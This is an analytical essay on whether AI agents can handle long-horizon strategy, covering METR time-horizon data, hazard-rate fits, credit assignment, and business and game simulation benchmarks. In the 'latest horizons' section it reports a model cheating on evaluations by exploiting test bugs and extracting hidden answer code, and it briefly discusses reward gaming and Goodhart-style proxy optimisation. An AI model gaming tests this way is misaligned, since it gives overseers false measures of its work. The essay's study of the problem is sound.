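The next test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. Adding numbers is an unusually easy test, because the order doesn't matter and a model could in principle do many of the additions in parallel. But if poor execution kept AI systems from carrying out long plans, this was already becoming less of an obstacle in 2025.

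### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

METR's measurements come from more realistic work. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for them. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is always the same if it has not failed yet. The minutes are those a human would need for the task. The success rate on a task of length t is then

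S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% task time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant hazard implies that the 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. METR has published both figures for many systems:

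| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

The first three rows use METR's original task suite, and the last uses a larger one from January 2026. Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to his prediction, given how noisy the data are. The later systems fit his prediction less well. Claude Opus 4.5 could do far longer tasks than GPT-5 at a 50% success rate, but hardly longer ones at 80%.

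Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines break down or patients die:

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the overall length scale and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every system, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

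On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 3.1^(1/k), or about 6.6 for k = 0.6, which is closer to the recent figures. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio implies a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of k for it was similar to those for other systems. Ord found this puzzling and suspected there was too little data on any single system.

Hamilton considered a falling hazard reassuring for long tasks, since it would mean that agents don't accumulate errors and even get better as they go. But the curve doesn't establish that, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord had already noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task, but the overall success rate falls to 80% at about 7 minutes and 50% at about 49, a ratio of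 almost 7. The hazard appears to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

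In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precise the measurements are. Zhao proposes testing for this with repeated runs instead. If the hazard is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. The task length at which two runs both succeed 50% of the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. It should be at most half that horizon if the hazard falls during a task, and at least half if it rises.

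In METR's data it was typically about 70–76% for the strongest systems. Zhao found no system for which the data clearly supported a falling hazard, and for the five strongest in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising one. This assumes, among other things, that repeated runs don't share causes of failure, such as a server problem. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed humans. A rising hazard could also mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need. Separating these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

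The disagreement matters most at high success rates. A plan with 50 parts, each 99% reliable, succeeds about 60% of the time, so its planner needs to know the agent's 99% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 50 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Hamilton estimates that telling the candidate curves apart could require more than 10,000 tasks.

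### The latest horizons

METR's time-horizon estimates have become less precise as AI systems have improved. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it introduced in January 2026. That suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR, 2026), but only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical model also affects the estimates more near the top of the suite. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, according to a March note by METR (2026).

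METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods, more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

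Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest measurements for METR on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that METR added much longer tasks and that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week. It also says that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, but that the systems still fall short of people on work that depends on judgement. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, though a working week is plausible given the earlier trend.

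At that rate, the horizon would go from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. It would still be a horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the result. Ord notes that they involve no other agents and only lax limits on resources. By contrast, a company entering a new market faces competitors who react to it, has a limited budget, and may have to decide halfway through that its goal was wrong.

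METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. So these tasks require an agent to keep track of what it has tried and to change course. But the agent can run the program after every change, while a strategist has to choose a plan before seeing how the next five years turn out.

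METR has some direct evidence that agents' performance depends on the kind of task. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and substantially worse in later work that judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons also differ greatly between fields, although it had to use less detailed data for the comparison. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five difficult tasks, including one based on rated conceptual arguments, which is closer to strategic judgement than debugging is.

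Longer horizons nevertheless weaken the version of premise 3 in which AI can't do strategy because its errors build up after an hour or a day. The version based on feedback still stands, because nobody has shown that agents can recover from mistakes that stay hidden for years.

### What correction along the way can achieve

Theory explains why it matters so much whether an agent gets corrected. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied a learner that copies an expert, such as a program trained on recordings of a good driver. The learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the kinds of situations that the expert got into. Over T steps, one might expect about εT mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proved that the total cost can instead grow with

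εT²

Errors can build up when a system learns by copying an expert, because a mistake can put the system in a situation the expert never faced. If a car drifts towards the edge of the road, the recordings of the expert's driving don't cover that situation, because the expert didn't drift. The system has no training for it and may make mistakes at every remaining step.

With ε = 1% and no recovery after the first mistake, the learner makes about 0.5 mistakes on average in 10 steps and 2.0 in 20 steps, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the number of mistakes. A learner that recovered immediately would average 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 0.2 in 20.

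Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell offered a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner adds those answers to its training data. After enough rounds, the total error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited further error.

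That proviso is serious for strategy, because later advice cannot undo a bankruptcy or a lost war. Errors in a plan that risks such outcomes can still grow at the worse rate. The remedy also needs an expert who knows the right action. A driving instructor can identify it within seconds, but it is unclear who could do so for a government in the third year of a ten-year plan. Replanning, or revising a plan at intervals in light of what has happened, can also limit the damage, but only if the planner can recognise that something has gone wrong.

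Another result concerns planners whose model of the world is itself inaccurate. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues asked in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) how far ahead such a planner should look. Planning algorithms commonly weight a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1. This gives an effective horizon H of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps. If the rewards that matter extend over a horizon H₀ and e stands for the error in the model, a simplified form of their upper limit on the loss is

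(H₀ − H) + 2eH²

Both terms are measured in units of the largest reward available in one step. The left-hand term is the loss from not planning far enough ahead, which shrinks as the horizon grows. The right-hand term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with the square of the horizon. If we treat e as fixed, their sum is smallest at H = 1/(4e), as long as this is below H₀. The best horizon is 25 steps when e is 0.01 and 50 steps when e is 0.005. Because e is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, doubling the best horizon takes about four times as much data.

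The result applies to small, well-defined decision problems, and it gives a limit on the loss, which can differ from the actual loss. But the reason for it is quite general. A planner that looks further ahead can choose among more plans, and if its model is poor, some of them look excellent by chance. This is the same problem as overfitting in statistics.

The result supports Barak and Edelman's suspicion of deep plans in poorly understood domains, and Barak's view that long-term strategy should work through concrete metrics. A planner can serve a distant goal better by looking only a short way ahead. But the best horizon depends on how accurate the planner's model is, so an AI with a more accurate model of a market than its human rivals should plan further ahead than they do, and could gain from it.

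### A game with hidden rules

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested language models in a small world that they had to understand while acting in it. The player moves around a square grid, collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. It sees only the 5×5 area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Some tiles follow rules that the player isn't told. Hazards spread, the player is teleported every 50 steps, and its actions become less reliable after 100 steps. It can use energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden tiles.

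The researchers played 50 random games per model on each of three grid sizes. Larger grids generally require longer plans.

| Model | Wins on 6×6 | Wins on 8×8 | Wins on 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 (without reasoning) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, although the decline wasn't steady for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini won more often than the larger GPT-5.2 on the 10×10 grid, and Gemini 3 Flash won more often than the larger Gemini 3 Pro on the 8×8 grid. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that success depends on whether a model's way of playing suits the kind of uncertainty it faces.

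That is plausible, but the reversals are weak evidence for it. GPT-5 mini won 15 of its 50 games on the largest grid and GPT-5.2 won 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gemini 3 Flash's lead of 21 wins to 14 would not be statistically significant either. When the researchers changed one source of difficulty at a time, moderate noise sometimes seemed to help. But each of those results rests on only five games, so a single win moves the rate by 20 percentage points.

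GPT-5 mini spent more of its early steps scanning and revealing tiles than the other leading models did. When it won on the largest grid, it took 42 steps on average, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2, and incurred far smaller penalties. GPT-5.2 is nominally the stronger model, but it gathered less information at the start. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka note that they never told the models to save steps or maximise the score, though their prompt did mention that actions have costs.

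## Why strategic judgement is hard to train and to test

An AI agent can carry out every step correctly and still follow a bad strategy. Premise 3, that skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to strategy, therefore also depends on whether an AI system could learn to choose good strategies. AI systems get good at checkable tasks by attempting them many times and finding out what worked. A ten-year strategy produces one result after ten years, and it is hard to tell which of the thousands of decisions along the way caused it.

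### Credit assignment

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to success. Working out which actions those were is the credit assignment problem. The simplest solution gives every action in an attempt the same credit:

credit = reward of this attempt − average reward

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts and gets a reward of 1 for each success. Every action in a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.6, and every action in a failed attempt gets −0.4. Some good actions get negative credit because the attempt failed for other reasons. But good actions occur more often in successful attempts than bad actions do, so these errors average out over many attempts.

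Longer attempts generally need more averaging. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that agents' attempts now run from 10 to more than 100 turns. If a single wrong action at turn 3 makes an attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. Many developers therefore train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success from each situation. An action gets credit if it raises that estimate. But unless someone also grades the individual steps, the critic has to learn its estimates from the same final results.

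Barak and Edelman consider long horizons a fundamental obstacle to this kind of learning. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability d of leading to a dead end. As in a plan where nobody repairs a mistake, the chance that an attempt gets through to a reward is

(1 − d)^H

If d is 10%, about 35% of 10-step attempts succeed, but only 0.5% of 50-step attempts and one in 38,000 100-step attempts do. If an agent never succeeds, it has nothing to imitate. But the success rate depends on the agent as well as the horizon. If d is 1%, 37% of 100-step attempts succeed, so an agent that is already competent has plenty of successes to learn from. Developers usually start reinforcement learning with a model that has learned a great deal from human text, which helps it avoid many dead ends.

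The signal can also fade without any dead ends, as Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, showed for processes with many stages, such as chip manufacturing. Later stages blur the difference between a good early step and a bad one. If each stage preserves at most a share η (eta) of the statistical difference, n final results allow a learner to judge steps at most about

ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

stages before the end. Here Δ² measures how different the good and bad versions were immediately after the step. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million results reach back about 110 stages, and doubling their number adds fewer than seven. Ten results reach back no stages at all. As with forecasts of chaotic systems, the reach grows only with the logarithm of the effort.

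Nothing fades if η is 1, which happens when different situations always lead to different successors. Some strategic decisions may come close to this. For example, a company that builds a factory in the wrong country still has it there years later. Inspecting along the way also helps, because each inspection restarts the decay.

### When a long horizon is not much harder

If a building has 100 rooms in a row, and each room has one door to the next room and one to the street, someone who picks doors at random has a one in 2^100 chance of reaching the end. Someone who remembers which doors led to the street needs at most 101 attempts, because every failure rules out one door. The task is easy for the second person only because the rooms stay the same and they can always start again.

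Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* They refuted a conjecture that the number of attempts a learner needs must grow at least polynomially with the horizon. Their algorithm records what each action did in each situation and recombines these observations to work out how untried plans would have turned out. The number of attempts it needs grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon.

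The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a total reward between 0 and 1, and a learner that can make repeated attempts under the same rules. The number of attempts it guarantees to be enough also grows steeply with the number of situations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that number is a trillion for ten situations, ten actions and a permitted error of 0.1. A practical learner would probably need far fewer, but a company faces vastly more than ten situations and can't repeat its first decade.

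Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from final results is at most polynomially worse than learning from feedback on every step, if the data cover the situations and actions that matter. In their bound, doubling the horizon requires eight times as much data for the same error. Emadi replies that coverage gets exponentially worse with the horizon in the processes he studies. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves an exponential gap between the two kinds of feedback for some learners that collect their own data.

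Barak and Edelman were right to claim only that the signal *may* shrink exponentially. The length of the horizon matters less than whether situations recur and whether the learner can retry them. AlphaZero had both advantages in chess, but a company that has entered a market and provoked a price war cannot undo its entry and try something else.

### Training on long tasks today

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models to reason, write software and use tools. In 2022, Barak and Edelman could still write that it had had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. Zhang includes 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 on credit assignment for language models trained this way and on closely related problems.

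In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how this works on long tasks. They trained a model to operate a Linux computer through typed commands, and its longest attempts used more than 300 tool calls. Each of the 15,000 training tasks had its own isolated environment and a set of hidden tests. One task might be to search hundreds of versions of a program for the change that introduced a fault, fix the fault and prove that the fix works.

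A single batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of computer time. At first the model received only a pass or a fail for each attempt, and it never improved on its starting version. The researchers then rewarded it for the number of tests it passed. Its success rate on 89 separate tasks rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, although part of the gain may come from other improvements to the training. On a benchmark with much longer tasks, it reached 27.9%.

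Other teams are mainly trying to produce more tasks of this kind. *ToolVerse* (2026) describes training environments built from 422 real-world sources with about 4,438 tools, and *ToolSpace* (2026) used more than 200,000 recorded interactions to train models with up to 744 billion parameters. Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University built 16,665 office-style tasks in 40 professional fields for *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026). *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (March 2026) called training such agents an open challenge and noted that most of what researchers knew came from short tasks.

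In this work, "long" means many dependent steps, not a long wait for the result, so its success doesn't show that AI systems can learn from results that arrive after ten years.

### Why ten-year strategies supply too few results

Suppose that an average strategist succeeds half of the time and a better one 55% of the time. An observer wants an 80% chance of recognising the better strategist, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The standard formula gives the number of independent outcomes this takes:

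n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Someone who gets a result every week would need 15 years, while someone who pursues ten-year strategies one after another would need 7,800 years. Even a strategist who succeeds 70% of the time would need about 47 outcomes, or 470 years of ten-year strategies. If the observer also has to measure the average strategist's success rate, the comparison takes about 1,560 outcomes for each strategist.

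Unlike a human executive, an AI could run 780 companies at once and deliver all the results in ten years. But those results wouldn't be independent, because a recession or a war affects many companies together. If the outcomes have a correlation of ρ (rho) with each other, n of them are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 780 companies are worth about 20 independent outcomes, and adding more companies can never bring the figure above 20. Comparing each company with similar rivals would remove some of the shared luck. Graded results, such as profits, also contain more information than a verdict of success or failure. These methods could reduce the number considerably, but the wait for each result would still be ten years.

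The calculation applies to training as well as testing, since a learner that sees only successes and failures has to detect the same small differences. An AI that succeeds 55% of the time could have a real and valuable advantage that nobody can demonstrate, so the calculation is not evidence that all strategists are equally good.

### What people can learn from experience

Psychologists have studied the same problem in human experts. Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for his work on skilled experts such as fire commanders. They had expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

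Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because share prices already reflect any reliable public cue. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular environments despite the large role of chance, because the best moves reliably improve the odds of success.

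Feedback can also be quick but misleading. In one story, an early 20th-century physician had a talent for predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. Similarly, a company that expects a product to fail might stop advertising it and so cause it to fail.

Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts among the tasks that offer almost no reliable cues, partly because of Tetlock's early results. This now looks too sweeping, because specialists in Tetlock's long-range study did well at identifying future nuclear powers 25 years ahead. They had very few results from earlier 25-year forecasts to learn from, so they must have acquired their skill from past cases and technical knowledge. Prompt feedback on the task itself is therefore not always necessary, at least for deliberate judgement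 as opposed to intuition.

AI may also have less difficulty with strategic judgement than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgements with simple statistical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Statistical rules can include weak cues that people miss, and they give the same answer whenever the cues are the same. But building such a rule requires a measurable result, many similar cases and conditions that don't change too much in the meantime, all of which are scarce for ten-year strategies.

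Training an AI by trial and error on real ten-year strategies is therefore impractical, and an AI that becomes good at strategy will have to learn it some other way.

### Learning from the written record

Language models can read about far more strategies than any person could live through. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens (word fragments) a year, and they expected future AI systems to train on about a trillion. At that rate, a worker would need 500,000 years to take in as much, although their essay says five million. Models can read military histories, company accounts and court files, often with decades of hindsight. An AI could learn the questions that nuclear proliferation specialists have found useful without waiting 25 years to discover them.

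The record is biased, however. Kahneman and Klein note that a common type of business book celebrates leaders whose gut decisions succeeded, although many of those leaders were mostly lucky. Such books are less likely to cover leaders who made the same decisions and failed.

A more basic problem is that writers don't record everything the decision-makers knew. Zhang proves that records of situations, actions and results can then fail to show even whether an action helps or harms. Suppose that half of all companies receive a private report that leads them to expand abroad, while the rest stay at home, and that all of them succeed. Expansion is the better policy for a company picked at random if the companies that expanded would have failed at home and the others would have succeeded anywhere. It is the worse policy if the companies that stayed would have failed abroad and the others would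 have succeeded anywhere. The record is the same in both cases, so reading more of it wouldn't help.

Real records are often better than this, because memoirs and leaked documents reveal some of the private information, and accidents sometimes force similar companies to take different paths. The written record can probably bring an AI to roughly the level of well-read human experts. It is less clear how the record could take an AI far beyond them, since it doesn't include the results of strategies nobody has tried.

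### Breaking a strategy into checkable parts

Feedback on individual steps avoids the long wait for an outcome. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that models trained to judge mathematical solutions with feedback on each step clearly outperformed those trained only with feedback on whole solutions. In mathematics, a competent reader can usually tell at once whether a step is valid. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that it is an open question whether this training carries over to fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut. In strategy, the value of a step often depends on what follows, so nobody can reliably grade it when it is taken.

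Companies can measure stand-ins instead, such as market share. Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI adviser that recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share. This works if the share later brings in profits, but it is ruinous if customers leave as soon as the price goes up. Market share looks equally good in both cases, so an AI trained to increase it would learn to recommend selling at a loss either way. The better it became at gaining share, the more damage it could do when the customers don't stay. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

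Even in tasks much simpler than strategy, developers have to guard against models that collect reward without doing the work. Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose tests were too weak for this reason. A combination of measures can be harder to satisfy by accident. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* reports an experiment in which training examples were selected using exact automatic checks, an AI judge, or the average of the two. The resulting models scored 14.9, 15.6 and 22.1 respectively on a benchmark of long tasks.

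Grading every step of a plan correctly may not show whether the whole plan will work. Emadi points out that a system rewarded for the number of correct steps learns to get most of them right, which isn't enough if a single mistake can bankrupt a company.

Alternatively, skill at short tasks might extend to longer ones of the same kind. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a system that learns to reach nearby goals can become better at reaching distant ones. That seems plausible when a long route consists of familiar short ones. The skill would not carry over if the long task contained something that the short ones never did, such as a competitor who takes three years to respond.

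### Practice in simulated worlds

A simulated decade can pass in minutes, and a developer can restart it from any point. An AI could therefore see 780 results in a day and try many decisions in the same situation, which would give it the advantages AlphaZero had in chess.

An AI trained in a simulator learns useful strategies only if the simulator's rules are close enough to those of the world. If the simulated competitors never copy a successful product, for example, the AI would learn to spend everything on inventing products and nothing on defending them, and a real competitor could exploit this within a year. Strong training makes the problem worse, because the AI searches for whatever earns the most in the simulator, including strategies that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

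Simulations of office work can easily be too simple. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* compared folders of files that a language model had invented with folders of real files for the same types of work. The real folders contained 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types. Details unrelated to the work, such as which program runs the agent, can also affect results. The researchers trained one model on examples from Claude Code and another on examples from OpenClaw. When they tested both in Claude Code, the model trained on Claude Code examples scored 24.2 and the other scored 16.1. On a different benchmark run in OpenClaw, the model trained on OpenClaw examples scored higher. In a third program that neither had trained on, the gap was only 2.7 points, so much of the skill did transfer.

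Developers can compare a simulated office with a real one in an afternoon. But to check a simulator's predictions about the tenth year of a strategy, they need real strategies that have run for ten years. These are scarce, which also makes it hard to test strategists. Developers can check the simulator's short-term predictions, such as how customers react to a price rise, but small errors in these can add up over a simulated decade.

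One remedy is to train the AI in many simulated worlds with different rules, so that it can't rely on the quirks of any one world. It would have to learn habits that work under most rules, such as testing a market before investing heavily or keeping money in reserve. This could still fail if all the worlds leave out the same thing, such as a government that changes the law when one company becomes too powerful.

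## AI systems in simulated and real strategy

Simulated companies can test AI systems as well as train them. A language model that has never practised on a simulation has to run the company with skills it learned from text and from checkable tasks such as coding. Its performance is therefore a fairly direct test of premise 3, that skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to strategy. The developer gets the result within hours, but for a model that plays only once, the benefits of an early decision can still take simulated years to appear.

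### A battery company for eight years

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation widely used for teaching in business schools. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. About 80% of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer technology that few customers want yet. Each year, the player forecasts sales and sets a price for each technology, then divides a research budget among five possible improvements to each, for a total of 14 numbers.

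Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery, and the player can soften the fall but not prevent it. Demand for supercapacitors takes off only after several years of research into the features customers care about, but sales can then grow very quickly. A player who ignores supercapacitors can make good profits and still end with a shrinking company. One who invests too heavily too early uses up the profits meant to pay for the research.

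The game can also end early. The company fires the player if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if they stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if the company loses money three years in a row.

Nobody tells the player whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, total revenue and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. They rescaled each result so that the worst run in the data got 0 and the best got 1, then took the average:

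score = (profit + revenue + final supercapacitor revenue) / 3

Models might have read guides to winning Back Bay Battery, a well-known simulation, so the researchers disguised it. They renamed the company EnergyCo, turned supercapacitors into "Quantum Storage Cells" and rewrote the background briefing. When they asked six models how to win the original, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials, but none of the six gave any useful advice about the EnergyCo version.

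The human comparison group was 249 MBA students at a leading American university, who each played for one to two hours between 2018 and 2025. Allen and McDonald counted only their first full attempts. The students were taking a course that covered this kind of dilemma, which probably helped them.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the students. Several lighter models from the first half of 2025 beat the student average, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, then o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But more advanced models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, again did worse than the students. Up to o4-mini, models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, also tended to run the battery company better, but among the newest models, those with higher scores tended to run it worse.

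The advanced models earned high profits but invested very little in supercapacitors. GPT-5 wrote in one explanation that it would "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times". A program gave each model the relevant information every year and entered its decisions, so the low investment looks like a failure of strategy and is unlikely to be the result of lost records or clumsy use of tools.

### How much the battery result proves

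Allen and McDonald conclude that the leading models of 2025 were surprisingly weak at managing strategic uncertainty, but their own checks make this less clear. In an endnote, they report that o3-mini often did well because its cautious prices kept it from being fired. In many runs it ended with about $50 million in supercapacitor revenue despite investing very little in the technology. When the models could not be fired, o3-mini did noticeably worse and GPT-5.2, a newer model, came first. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and sold few supercapacitors. So the top score in the main test had little to do with foresight, and at least one advanced model did not share the weakness.

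Which run wins also depends on how the score weights each measure. Suppose a cautious run scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0 for supercapacitors, while a balanced run scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the balanced run wins by 0.53 to 0.40. If profit counted for 60% of the score and the other two for 20% each, the cautious run would win by 0.60 to 0.52. A model that isn't given the goal could reasonably prioritise profit.

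Misunderstanding the goal is probably not the whole explanation, though. Allen and McDonald repeated the test with an instruction to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still scored lower than the lighter models had without the instruction. The lighter models overreacted, spending so much on the new technology that the company lost money and fired them much earlier.

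A more basic problem is that the designers of Back Bay Battery built into its rules the lesson that established companies lose when they neglect a new technology. In reality, many new technologies fail, so refusing to invest in one isn't always a mistake. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) objects that such simulations test performance against known payoffs, not foresight about uncertain outcomes. A model that recognises the textbook case could outscore one that treats it as an open question.

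### Five longer simulations

Back Bay Battery requires only eight rounds of decisions. Newer simulations involve hundreds or thousands of actions, and the model usually has to find the information it needs.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a start-up with $200,000 to run for one simulated year. The model chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and pays salaries that rise with every completed job. About a third of the clients increase the amount of work after the model accepts their contract, making the deadline nearly impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35% of the advertised payment. The model can identify these clients only from its own record of failures.

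*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these simulations, puts each model in charge of a football club for 20 simulated years, with the same starting budget as its 15 rivals. The model trades players, negotiates contracts, picks teams and invests in facilities and young players, who take years to develop. Players' true abilities stay hidden because every scout's estimates have a permanent bias. Sellers also have a hidden minimum price, which they raise after each rejected bid.

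Two other simulations cover months. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket built from real sales records, in which the model manages 96 products, each with five possible suppliers, for 180 days. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates 90 days of a coffee supply chain with two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model runs one roaster, and copies of another language model run the other five firms.

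*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer game Civilization V, in which eight players build rival civilisations over hundreds of turns. Each language model sets only the broad strategy, and the game's own AI carries it out.

| Simulation | Length | Models tested | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | 1 year | 12, three runs each | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million | $200,000 starting capital |
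| FM-Bench | 20 years | 15, three runs each | Claude Fable 5, 90.9 points | 95.5 for a script that sees hidden information, 17.1 for one that doesn't |
| RetailBench | 180 days | 7, best run of each | GPT-5.5, net worth of 24,351 | 131,510 for a script that sees hidden information |
| CoffeeBench | 90 days | 8, three runs each | Claude Sonnet 5.5, net income of $15,925 | $3,163 for a simple script |
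| CivBench | hundreds of turns | 7, in 307 games | Kimi K2.5, rating of 1503 | 1500 for the game's rule-based strategist |

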